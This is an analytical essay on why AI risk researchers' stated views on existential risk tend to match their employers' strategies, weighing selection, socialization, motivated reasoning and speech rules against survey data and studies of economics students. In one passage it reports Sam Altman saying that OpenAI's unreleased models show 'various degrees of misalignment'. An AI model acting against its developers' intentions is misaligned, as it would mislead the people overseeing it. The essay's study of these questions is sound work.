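# Why AI Risk Researchers' Stated Views Converge with Their Employers' Strategies

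## Employers, stated views and the explanations on offer

AI risk researchers study how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm and what might prevent it. Much of their work concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Some work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others work at nonprofits, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), or at safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models.

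AI risk researchers' stated views about the danger often fit their employer's strategy, and surveys show that risk estimates cluster somewhat by workplace. A lab researcher will typically say that powerful AI is dangerous but that careful people can build it, while a MIRI researcher will typically say that nobody should build it yet. An easy explanation is that people say whatever keeps them employed. That may be right in some cases, but there are several more ordinary explanations, and how far an outsider should trust either researcher depends on which one is true.

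### What each strategy presupposes

A lab that warns about AI while building it needs to believe that the danger is serious enough to justify spending on safeguards but manageable enough that carrying on is still right. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes this position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that companies could not build it safely. He also rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, since the risk depends on what developers and governments do. OpenAI's leaders reach a similar position from a different premise. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the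 future*, dated November 30, 2026, they describe human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Both companies have held back some releases, and OpenAI paused some work in August 2026, but neither was stopping, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported.

MIRI's strategy depends on a much more pessimistic belief. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI says its objective is to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that "nothing less than this" will prevent disaster. Somebody who thought ordinary safeguards would probably work could hardly justify spending a nonprofit's whole budget on a global shutdown, and might well think the campaign harmful. MIRI currently describes human extinction as the default outcome. It says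 the only reasonable response is a complete stop until researchers have solved the alignment problem, meaning they know how to make a very capable AI system pursue the goals people intend for it.

Government safety institutes test AI models and advise ministers. The British one, the AI Security Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and tests leading models before companies release them. This work presupposes that the risks are real, that tests can detect them and that governments will act on the results, but it doesn't require a particular view on whether superintelligence would kill everyone. An institute would have little to offer ministers if its scientists concluded that no test could help or that there was nothing worth testing for. Ministers also decide what the institute is for. When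 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced changes to its remit, the UK government promised in its press release that a "revitalised" institute would raise public confidence in AI and drive its uptake. Researchers there therefore have an employer that wants more uptake, though they may not care about it themselves.

### Stated, private and house views

An organization's house view is the position that its strategy presupposes and its leaders state. A person's stated view is what they say about risk to a given audience, and their private view is what they believe, whether or not they say it. The expression gap is the difference between a person's stated and private views. It can run either way. A worried lab employee may sound calmer in public than at home, and a MIRI employee with private doubts may sound more certain in public.

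Published documents mix researchers' views with their employers'. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives "the current view of MIRI's research scientists", which is that smarter-than-human AI, if it arrives this decade, will bring an unprecedented catastrophe. The wording reports what some employees think, but the claim is also the premise of the organization's strategy and appears on its website. An outside reader can't tell from it whether every scientist agrees or how firmly. An essay listed among MIRI's updates in the autumn of 2026 has one named writer, Aaron Scher, but three of the organization's leaders endorsed it "on behalf of MIRI", which made one employee's stated view the organization's position. Such a position can be much firmer than the beliefs the staff share. In its 2024 mission and strategy update, MIRI described its people as sharing only "a loose set of intuitions", and wanted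 no more than that built into the organization, so that it could drop any belief that turned out wrong.

The definition of a stated view mentions an audience because the same words can mean different things to different audiences. AI researchers often give their estimate of the chance of catastrophe as a single number, called p(doom). According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. The public hears a safety alarm, much as passengers would if Boeing's head of safety gave one-in-ten odds of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft. A researcher who gives 10% to both a colleague and a reporter has been equally candid with each, but they will come away with different impressions. An expression gap arises if the researcher anticipates this and chooses milder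 words for the reporter.

### Where each explanation acts

A person's stated view breaks down into three parts:

> stated view = view before joining + change in private view since joining + expression gap

The first two terms add up to the person's private view today. The formula is true by definition, so it isn't evidence for one explanation over another. It is useful because any explanation of how employees come to sound like their employer must involve at least one of the terms, and each term calls for different evidence. The view can be a probability of existential catastrophe by some date, with each change measured in percentage points, up or down. Log-odds are a better scale where estimates differ a lot, because going from 1% to 2% doubles the risk, while going from 50% to 51% barely changes it. The same sum holds for the average view of a whole staff. The terms could be estimated by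 following people before, during and after a job.

Selection acts on the views people hold before they join. People with certain views apply, get hired or stay, and nobody has to change their mind. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to citing, without a caveat, surveys of OpenAI and DeepMind researchers who work on long-term AI. The commenter compared this to citing specialists in the philosophy of religion, most of whom are theists, to show that most philosophers are theists. Outsiders are not a neutral sample either, because they have also been filtered. In *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a thread on the same forum about why expert forecasters put the risk lower than AI specialists do, one participant granted that perhaps only people with a p(doom) above 1% bother to become safety researchers, but pointed out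 that forecasters who came to think the risk was above 1% may already have left forecasting for AI safety.

Attrition is the part of selection that depends on who leaves, and the formula must be applied to it with care. If those who leave a lab always disagreed with it, their departure changes only the average view that the remaining staff held before joining. If they grew alarmed while working there, their departure also removes the largest changes of mind from the average, so the job will seem to have hardly affected the remaining staff.

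Three explanations concern the second term, the change in private view since joining. Socialization is change that comes from colleagues, training and daily work, as a newcomer learns which worries the team takes seriously and which it dismisses. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion that suits one's income, career or self-image. Shared evidence is agreement that arises because colleagues see the same facts, some of which are not public. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the company's unreleased models show "various degrees of misalignment"; unlike most outsiders, his staff can examine those models. The British institute's staff get some of this access through their tests before release. All three processes could produce the same record, in which a person's estimate has moved closer to the employer's view a year after joining. Only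 shared evidence gives much reason to expect the later estimate to be better, and even that evidence may be lopsided, for example if a team sees every test its safeguards passed but knows little about attacks nobody has tried.

Speech rules can widen the expression gap. They include contracts, publication review, communications policies and the duties of officials. A non-disparagement agreement, for example, is a contract that forbids criticism of an employer, often even after the person has left. Under strict enough rules, an evenly divided workforce could appear unanimous in public. People may also withhold their views out of tact or loyalty where no rule exists, so it is risky to infer candour from a permissive contract.

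Stated views and the house view can also converge because the house view changes, a possibility the explanations so far have left out. Founders are the clearest example. Amodei's stated view matches Anthropic's strategy because he helped design the strategy around it. MIRI began in 2000 with the aim of accelerating progress toward smarter-than-human AI, and it changed course after Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, concluded that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem. People below the top have some influence on strategy too. Amodei writes that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that after a few such messages the other companies become much more interested in the practice. A new finding can also change the staff's views and the strategy at the same time. An observer who compared views with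 strategy on a single date couldn't distinguish any of these cases from pressure on employees.

### Agreement, truth and incentives

Suppose that a MIRI researcher would say AI is likely to kill everyone whether or not it were so. A listener who knows this learns nothing about AI from the claim, so she should return to her earlier view rather than conclude that AI is safe. The standard measure of how much the claim should change her view is the probability that the researcher makes it if it is true, divided by the probability that the researcher makes it if it is false. Multiplying her prior odds by this ratio gives her new odds. When income or hiring determines what the researcher says, the ratio is one and her odds don't change. The researcher's statement would count against the claim only if the ratio were below one, meaning that the researcher was more likely to make the claim when it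 was false, and none of the listed explanations implies that.

The explanations differ in how close they bring the ratio to one. Under strict speech rules, a public statement may be worthless as evidence, while the private view behind it would still be informative if anyone could learn it. Selection doesn't change the quality of each person's original reasons, but it makes a headcount nearly useless because the number of employees who agree depends partly on whom the organization hired. Shared evidence keeps the ratio well above one, although a hundred colleagues who read the same test results are closer to one independent source than to a hundred.

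There is a simpler reason not to treat researchers' agreement with their employers as a refutation of their views. MIRI and Anthropic contradict each other on whether companies can safely keep building more capable AI. They can't both be right, and employees of whichever is closer to the truth hold the better view, even though it matches the strategy of the organization that pays them.

Another weakness of incentive explanations is that people can use them to argue in either direction. MIRI (2025) told prospective donors that it was unsure, partly because of its budget, whether it would hire one or two new communications staff or many more. A sceptic can say that alarm raises the money for those salaries. One participant in the *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* thread made roughly this argument about safety researchers in general, saying that their job security and status depend on the risk being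 high. Another found the idea baffling, because AI safety research would not be among the top thousand careers for someone who wanted to be rich and famous. Status may even discourage alarm. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarizing a podcast interview, relays the observation that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley.

At the labs, it is even harder to tell whether talk of risk helps or hurts the business. In one account, it is marketing. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the worry that labs use alignment work to look safety-conscious, and so avoid stricter mandates and attract idealistic engineers. Amodei says openly that responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers, which he considers a merit of the strategy. In the opposite account, talk of risk is bad for business. OpenAI's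 new safety monitoring adds a 20% computing overhead, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Both OpenAI and Anthropic are heading for stock market listings, and talk of extinction may put off investors. Amodei also says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Each of these facts is compatible with sincere concern, but also with a financial motive.

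A participant in the Tetlock thread made the general objection that such an explanation is too "easy to vary". The same argument could be reversed to claim that AI developers play down the risk for profit and standing, or applied unchanged to nuclear war or climate change. The participant didn't deny that motivated reasoning exists, or that it might account for some of the gap between forecasters and specialists, but wanted further evidence before believing it.

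The objection seems right about the loose version of the story, but predicting opposite biases at different employers is not always a defect. If people lean toward whatever suits their own employer, there should be excess alarm at MIRI and excess calm at a lab, so one hypothesis predicts both. The objection does rule out choosing the direction of the bias after hearing the view. For the labs, the version worth testing is probably that staff drift toward "serious but manageable", since the strategy depends on that belief and either extreme would conflict with it. Unfortunately, a sensible person might also reach that conclusion honestly, and would then be quite likely to apply for a job at a lab.

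## How closely researchers' risk estimates track where they work

The most direct evidence that risk estimates differ by workplace comes from a small survey in 2021. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, and asked contacts at five other organizations to pass it on: OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy, Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

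### Bensinger's survey

Both questions asked how likely it is that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been. In the first, the cause was too little technical AI safety research. In the second, it was AI systems failing to do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Answers to the second question differed a lot by employer:

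| Employer named by the respondent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI (5 people) | 80% | 70% |
| Any other employer (22 people) | 28% | 26% |
| OpenAI (included in the row above) | 21% | 26% |
| None (17 people) | 45% | 35% |
| All respondents (44 people) | 40% | 30% |

Only five respondents named MIRI as their employer, but they agreed closely. Their mean answer was 80% and their median was 70%, so none of them can have answered below 60%, since no answer can exceed 100%. Non-response is a more serious worry. Bensinger invited 17 people from MIRI, so 12 either didn't reply or didn't name their employer. Those 12 would have had to average about 6% to bring MIRI's mean down to the 28% among respondents who named other employers. That seems very unlikely given what MIRI says in public, so the gap between MIRI and the rest is probably real.

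The survey is much less useful for comparing the other employers with one another. Nobody marked DeepMind as their employer, although some of the 17 people who left the question blank may have worked there or at MIRI. Colleagues also disagreed with one another. At FHI, at least five people answered the second question with roughly 10% to 15%, but a technical safety researcher there answered 40%. Across all employers, the answers ranged from 2% to 96%.

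In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, the Berkeley center, OpenAI and DeepMind would put more than 10% on a claim close to his first question. Of the 19 technical and strategy researchers who named one of those employers in 2021, 11 (58%) did. He thought opinion had probably shifted since 2017, but also that the result cast some doubt on his prediction.

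Respondents stated these views to Bensinger, a MIRI employee known for high estimates. He removed their names before publishing the answers, so at least some of them knew he would see who had said what. He acknowledged that this might have pushed answers up, as might a forum argument about AI risk that prompted the survey.

### How the choice of respondents moves the average

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett had run a similar survey in August 2020. They invited 135 AI safety and governance researchers and received 75 replies. Respondents' mean estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 23%, and the median was 10%. The question also covered deliberate misuse of AI, which should have made these figures higher than Bensinger's, but they were much lower.

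In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion comparing the two surveys, one of the 2020 surveyors pointed to the mix of employers. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer in 2020 named MIRI, against five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. This accounts for some of the difference, but without the five MIRI respondents, Bensinger's mean only falls from 40% to about 35%, still well above the 2020 survey's 23%. Respondents to Bensinger's survey who named other employers had a median of 26%, against 10% in 2020.

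Bensinger suspected that the 2020 survey's answer format may have made low estimates look more normal, because 14 of the percentages it offered were below 10% and only two were above 90%. The organizations surveyed also differed, since the 2020 survey didn't go to OpenAI or DeepMind. Another participant in the discussion admitted to a habit that would affect any such survey. They had twice caught themselves in conversation giving unusually low probabilities for how soon transformative AI would arrive, because they thought high ones would put the listener off.

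Estimates differ even more between samples chosen in other ways. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, before hearing the speakers, gave a mean probability of 50.5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI. AI researchers gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% on nearly the same question in 2023. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers at a meeting about existential security gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Someone comparing average estimates from two workplaces without knowing how respondents were chosen could easily mistake a sampling difference for a difference between employers.

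Neither early survey included DeepMind's safety researchers, but in 2022 some members of its alignment team published their opinions on a list of arguments by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI will end in disaster. They spoke for themselves, not for DeepMind. They mostly accepted that a misaligned superintelligence could take over, but rejected his view that somebody must carry out one drastic act to stop everyone else from building such a system. They were split on several other arguments. Their answers fit a lab's strategy better than MIRI's, although they shared more of MIRI's premises than the difference between the two organizations' positions would suggest.

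### Newer surveys by sector and role

Recent surveys mostly record a person's sector or role, which only roughly indicates their employer. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

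Field's percentages for each role imply that the survey included only about eight safety researchers and 14 people in industry. The gap between safety researchers and academics is still large enough to take seriously, but the gap between academics and industry could easily be due to chance. Most of the safety researchers had come through a single fellowship in Cambridge, so their agreement may reflect who applies for it and what it teaches. They knew AI safety ideas much better than the other respondents did. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of, or had only heard of, instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation.

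O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed a far larger sample of 4,260 AI researchers, but they did so in June and July 2024 and the response rate was 7.6%. They expected views to differ between universities, firms and the public sector because the incentives differ. Researchers in firms were indeed more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and less likely to name environmental damage as their main worry (0% against 2% in universities and research organizations).

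Other answers suit employers less well. People in firms named hype as their main worry more often (7% against 4%), which would be surprising if they were just repeating their employers' marketing. Training only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission would be expensive for AI companies, but 43% of researchers in industry said companies should do so, close to the 47% among academics.

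Only about 3% of the whole sample named existential risk as their main worry. The figure is weak evidence of how likely they think extinction is, because someone can put the chance at 10% and still worry more about misinformation. But it does show that the typical AI researcher is a poor proxy for the people in Bensinger's survey, who had chosen to work on long-term risk.

"Industry" is also too broad a category, because it groups frontier labs, which have a house view on existential risk, with firms that probably don't, such as one that uses machine learning to route parcels. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes a more useful distinction by separating out frontier labs. It reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, held in August and September 2025, about AI systems that could automate AI research. Every interviewee at a frontier lab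 took the possibility seriously and described regular internal discussions of it. Academics had often given it little thought, and one called skepticism "a cultural thing in academia". A lab employee praised leaders who raised the worries unprompted and encouraged staff to think about them.

Lab researchers look calm compared with researchers at MIRI, but preoccupied with disaster compared with many academics. This fits the labs' position that the danger is serious but manageable. It also fits the simpler possibility that lab staff know more about what the newest models can do.

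Better evidence would require a survey with enough people from each kind of employer, as surveys of toxicologists have had. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, recorded whether they worked at a frontier lab or in government, but only nine worked at a lab and 12 in government. If four of the nine lab employees agreed with a statement, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share of all lab employees who agree would run from about 14% to 79%, even assuming the nine were a random sample.

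### Concern and seniority

Views may also differ by rank within a lab. In September 2026 Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes the post, which Marks wrote in a personal capacity. It is one manager's impression, and the senior people he knows best may be more worried than others of their rank. If he is right, most of the explanations on offer could account for it:

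- Senior staff may see more of the worrying evidence, such as results from unreleased models and reports of incidents.
- They tend to have joined earlier, when a lab was small and a larger share of applicants may have come because of existential risk. Later recruits may simply have wanted a good job.
- Labs may promote people who think hard about risk, or unworried people may leave sooner. If worried people leave sooner, attrition would weaken the pattern.
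- They have usually spent more years among worried colleagues.
- Some of them helped write the house view, so naturally they agree with it.
- They may feel safer saying that they are worried, in which case junior staff could be just as concerned in private.

Some testimony goes against the last of these, at least for statements to the press. Jacob Coxon, a researcher whose resignation from Anthropic prompted Marks's post, wrote in a message reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that many executives and senior researchers soften their wording in the press to "sound sensible". If Coxon is right, public statements make the difference between ranks look smaller than it is.

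Motivated reasoning is harder to reconcile with this pattern. Senior employees usually own more shares, so in its simplest form it predicts that they would be the least worried. Believing in great danger might make their work feel more important, but adding that after the fact makes explanations based on incentives too easy to vary.

### Disagreement inside organizations

The same episode produced some of the best evidence against strong convergence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger also conceded that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and that it is unclear whether it will find one. The estimate alone would fit Anthropic's strategy of building carefully, but the admission fits much less well with the belief that companies can build such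 systems safely, and Hubinger made it while employed there.

Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, gave a similar figure of at least 10% for human extinction and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Two researchers at rival labs gave nearly the same number, which counts against the idea that staff absorb a risk estimate specific to their lab, though it doesn't rule out pressures that all the labs share. More than 1,200 employees of several labs also signed a July 2026 statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Over half of respondents in a wider survey of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, as Sandle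 reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), but that overall majority is compatible with either large differences between employers or none.

Staff can also be less alarmed than their leaders. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". OpenAI's leaders warn about superintelligence, but in Coxon's description many employees get on with their work. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but believe they must develop the technology first because no rival would be as responsible, which is close to the company's official view. Coxon had just resigned in protest and may have judged former colleagues harshly.

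An OpenAI employee described something similar in an online discussion, with less reproach. The employee wrote that most people see their job as just a job, and care more about pay, pleasant colleagues and their families than about where the technology is heading. The company had roughly doubled in size every year, and groups of recruits from Google or Amazon had brought their old workplace cultures with them. Leaders of a company growing that fast would struggle to give everyone the same view of extinction risk. The safety researchers are a small part of that workforce, and they may agree with the leadership much more than the average employee does. A survey of all staff would not show this unless it reported their answers separately.

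## Selection: who applies, who is hired and who leaves

Differences between employers like the ones in Bensinger's survey could arise even if no researcher had ever changed their mind at work, because people's views can affect whether they apply for a job, whether they are hired and whether they stay.

### Schneider's model

Benjamin Schneider, an organizational psychologist, described these steps in *The People Make the Place* (1987). He argued that an organization behaves as it does mainly because of the people in it, and that they become more alike over time in three ways:

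1. Attraction: people apply to organizations that seem to suit them. Founders have a lasting influence here, because the first applicants respond to the founders' goals.
2. Selection, by which Schneider meant only hiring: the organization picks applicants who resemble the people already there.
3. Attrition: people who turn out not to fit leave.

The cycle then repeats with a more uniform staff. According to *Do People Make the Place?* (Bretz, Ash and Dreher, 1988), Schneider expected such an organization to become worse at responding to outside change, then to stagnate and perhaps die.

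Later researchers found better evidence that organizations employ different kinds of people than that any one step, whether applying, hiring or leaving, causes the difference. Schneider, Smith and colleagues (1998), in *Personality and organizations*, compared about 13,000 managers from 142 American organizations and found that their personalities differed between organizations, even within the same industry. A workplace that changed its managers' personalities would produce the same result. Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues, in *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level*, studied 6,582 workers and found that people in the same occupation also resemble one another. Some of the apparent difference between AI employers may therefore come from their mix of jobs, since an engineer and a policy writer might disagree about AI wherever they worked.

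Bretz and colleagues tested the attraction step by itself. They gave 211 students, most of them close to graduating, a personality questionnaire and showed them videos of interviews with two imaginary companies, one that rewarded individual performance and one that rewarded collective effort. Each student then received an offer from both and accepted one. Those who chose the individualistic company had a slightly greater need for achievement, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. All 14 traits together predicted the choice correctly for only 60% of students, which could easily be luck. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* reports a test of the attrition step that also did not support the idea that staff grow more alike.

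These are poor results for the model, but they concern personality. Sorting by belief about AI risk is probably stronger, because people who expect AI to kill everyone are aware of that belief and can read on an employer's website whether its leaders share it. A student choosing between two videos, by contrast, may hardly notice their own need for achievement.

### An invented example

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a lab could hire from 1,000 qualified candidates, 200 of whom are worried about AI. Half of the worried candidates apply, compared with a tenth of the others. The lab hires a fifth of the worried applicants and a tenth of the others. Over the next few years, a tenth of the worried employees leave, compared with half of the others.

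| Stage | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Applicants | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| Hired | 20 | 8 | 71% |
| Still employed | 18 | 4 | 82% |

In the end, 82% of the staff are worried, although nobody changed their mind or hid their views. An outsider who compared the staff with the original candidates might well conclude that working at the lab makes people worried.

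The contribution of each step is easier to see in odds, meaning the number of worried people divided by the number of others. The odds start at 200/800, or 0.25, and each step multiplies them by the ratio between the two groups' rates:

> 0.25 × (0.5 / 0.1) × (0.2 / 0.1) × (0.9 / 0.5) = 0.25 × 5 × 2 × 1.8 = 4.5

Odds of 4.5 to 1 mean that 82% of the staff are worried. The largest factor, 5, comes from the candidates' own decisions about where to apply. The lab did favor applicants who agreed with it, but most of the explanation lies elsewhere. If it had hired worried and unworried applicants at the same rate, 69% of the staff would still have been worried. If the lab's preference had been the only filter, the figure would have been 33%.

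A lab can also favour worried candidates without considering anyone's opinions, because those candidates are more likely to have spent years on safety research and so may be better qualified for a safety team. Bretz and colleagues note that employers also narrow the range of candidates by returning to the same universities and using the same tests. A lab that recruited mainly from one training programme, such as the Cambridge fellowship that most of Field's safety researchers came from, could hire people with fairly similar views even if its interviewers asked only about code.

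### Sorting among AI employers

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues around the end of 2020 after disagreements over the company's direction, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI lost some of the people most concerned about safety, and they made up Anthropic's entire initial workforce. The two workforces therefore differed from Anthropic's first day, before working there could have influenced anyone. The founders' views may still have changed during their years at OpenAI, so we can't infer from the split what they believed before they worked in AI.

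This kind of sorting changes the average view at each company but not the average across both. If a person who puts the risk at 30% moves from a lab where the average is 10% to one where it is 40%, both averages fall, even though nobody has become less worried. A rise in concern across all the labs would need another explanation, such as new recruits from outside the industry or people changing their minds.

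Later moves partly fit the pattern. Jan Leike and John Schulman both went from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 to work on alignment, Leike after publicly criticizing OpenAI's priorities. But Schulman left Anthropic within months, and people also change labs for pay, a promotion or a particular colleague, so a move is weak evidence of what somebody believes. Either sorting or years of conversation with worried colleagues could explain why Coxon found Anthropic's staff more aware of the risks than OpenAI's.

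Amodei says responsible practices attract recruits to Anthropic, but this kind of attraction probably weakens as a company grows and more people apply for the pay. The OpenAI employee's description of colleagues who see their work as just a job would fit this.

Some very worried people refuse to work at frontier labs because they think their work would speed up a dangerous technology or make a reckless company look responsible. Their refusal could make a lab's staff look more unanimous than the field. Suppose that, in the invented example, 50 of the 200 worried candidates don't apply because they believe nobody should build the technology, while 100 of the other 150 do apply. Every number in the table stays the same, but none of the lab's employees now think it should stop. An outsider might wrongly suspect that the lab silences people who hold that view.

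People who think the danger is imaginary probably don't often apply to a lab's safety team, since they rarely want to spend their careers on it. If people who think the danger is unmanageable also stay away, the team will tend to share the lab's view that it is serious but manageable.

### Do selfish students choose economics?

Critics have long suspected that studying economics makes students selfish, because its standard models assume that people act in their own interest. Another possibility is that selfish students choose economics. This is the same kind of question as the one about AI employers, but universities have much better data on it.

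In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) had pairs of students play a prisoner's dilemma for real money. Each player privately chose to cooperate or defect. Each received $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected, but if only one defected, that player got $3 and the other got nothing. Defecting therefore earned a player more whatever the other did, but both earned more if they both cooperated than if they both defected. Economics majors defected in 60.4% of their choices and other students in 38.8%. The gap nearly disappeared (28.6% against 25.9%) when players could first make unenforceable promises to cooperate. In a separate postal survey of professors, 9.3% of economists reported giving nothing to charity, against 1.1% to 4.2% in other groups of disciplines.

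To find out whether economics training was a cause of this difference, Frank and colleagues compared students at different stages, using only the games without promises. Among students of other subjects, those in their first two years defected 53.7% of the time, compared with 40.2% for those in their last two. Among economics majors, the rate was only slightly lower in the last two years, at 70.0% compared with 73.7%. But the older and younger students were different people, so the more cooperative economics students might just have switched subject.

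To address this, Frank and colleagues questioned the same students at the start and end of a term, asking, for example, how likely they would be to return a lost envelope containing $100. Answers became less honest most often in an economics class whose teacher stressed the prisoner's dilemma, less often in an economics class whose teacher did not, and least often in an astronomy class. This is better evidence that people changed, but it covers only one term and answers about imaginary situations. Frank and colleagues considered the evidence that economics training changes people much weaker than the evidence that economists differ from others.

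Frey and Meier (2003), in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, analysed 96,783 real donation decisions by 28,586 University of Zurich students over five semesters. Every semester, the university asked its students whether they wanted to give a few francs to two funds, one for needy students and one for foreign students. Economics and business students gave to at least one fund 61.8% of the time, compared with 68.7% for other students. A gap already existed when new students made their first decision, before they had attended a lecture (68.0% against 72.8%).

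The gap was wider among students in the later part of their degrees. This could reflect selection rather than teaching, because many students fail the exam that leads to the later part, and those who pass are not a random sample of those who started. When Frey and Meier compared each student's behavior across semesters, further training in economics had no significant effect. Most of the original difference came from future business students, of whom 61% gave during the first part of the degree, against 73% of those who went on to specialize in economics. Comparing a lab's recruits with its veterans on a single date would risk mistaking attrition for a change of mind in the same way.

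A third study, Bauman and Rose's *Selection or indoctrination* (2011), found both processes, but in different people. It followed donations at the University of Washington, where students could add $3 for either of two campaign groups when registering for classes. Bauman's *The Dismal Education* (2011) gives the figures for the 8,743 students. In a given term, about 5% of economics majors gave to a left-leaning activist group, compared with 8% of other arts and sciences majors. For a group campaigning on tuition fees, the figures were 10% and almost 15%. Economics classes had no significant negative effect on later giving by economics majors, but they reduced giving by students who majored in something else. Refusing to fund an activist group may reflect political disagreement more than selfishness, but the contrast between majors and non-majors is relevant either way. If AI labs work similarly,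 the employees whose views change most would be those who joined for the salary, because those who came for the mission already agreed with it.

More recent work is split. Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues compared changes in students' views across four economics courses and found no discernible effect on self-interest and little on policy opinions. In *Changing Minds*, Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer (2025) used surveys of about 300,000 American students at entry and graduation. After controlling for students' politics at entry and the subject they had planned to study, they found that studying a subject does change political views. Economics and business made students about 6 percentage points less likely than natural science did to call themselves liberal or far left, while the humanities and social sciences made them about 4 points more likely. Students who arrived more liberal also tended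 to choose subjects that moved them further left.

The Zurich study is the clearest demonstration of selection, but an opinion about AI risk is arguably more like a political opinion than a habit of giving to a student fund. If so, the parallel with political opinions suggests that selection has a large effect and that people's views also change, though by less.

### When selection is not enough

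If selection explained everything, a survey of recruits on the day before they started would already show the full difference in views between employers. Afterwards, each person's estimate of AI risk would change no more than the estimates of similar people who worked elsewhere. Everyone's estimate might still rise after an alarming new model, as long as the rise had nothing to do with their employer. Checking this requires surveying the same people more than once.

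Selection most clearly fails to explain the views of people who joined an organization before it adopted its position. Yudkowsky, for example, came to believe that AI was dangerous after helping to found MIRI, so he could not have been recruited for that belief. MIRI may still have attracted later staff who shared it.

Selection also doesn't fully explain the views of people who stayed when the strategy changed. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and is now heading for a stock market listing. An early employee who supports the present strategy may have been comfortable with it all along, may have been persuaded, or may be keeping quiet about doubts. Attrition helps to explain the agreement among those who remain, since some objectors left to found Anthropic, but it can't explain why anyone who stayed would have changed their mind.

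Counting who left is therefore a rough check on the explanation. Suppose the leaders of the invented lab decided that AI was safe after all, and a year later most of the staff agreed. Without new recruits, at least 15 of the 18 worried employees would have to leave before the four unworried ones became a majority. If most of the 18 still worked there, they had either changed their minds or stopped saying what they thought.

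## How working at an AI lab changes what people believe

When a person's estimate changes after they join a lab, socialization is one likely cause. Researchers studied it in other workplaces long before AI labs existed.

### What newcomers learn, and from whom

The best-known theory of how newcomers adapt to an organization comes from two MIT researchers, John Van Maanen and Edgar Schein. *How long are newcomers new in different occupations?* quotes their definition of this process, in which a person acquires "the social knowledge and skills necessary to assume an organizational role". Most of that knowledge, such as who approves a change and how late people work, has nothing to do with beliefs about the world. But a new engineer also learns which problems her colleagues take seriously, and at an AI lab these may or may not include existential risk.

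Epstein (1983), in *Socialization practices and their consequences*, dates the start of socialization to an applicant's first contact with the organization, often a recruiting interview. Amodei's essays on why Anthropic keeps building AI probably reach some applicants even earlier. If an essay persuades someone who then applies, it's hard to say whether their agreement with the company comes from selection or socialization.

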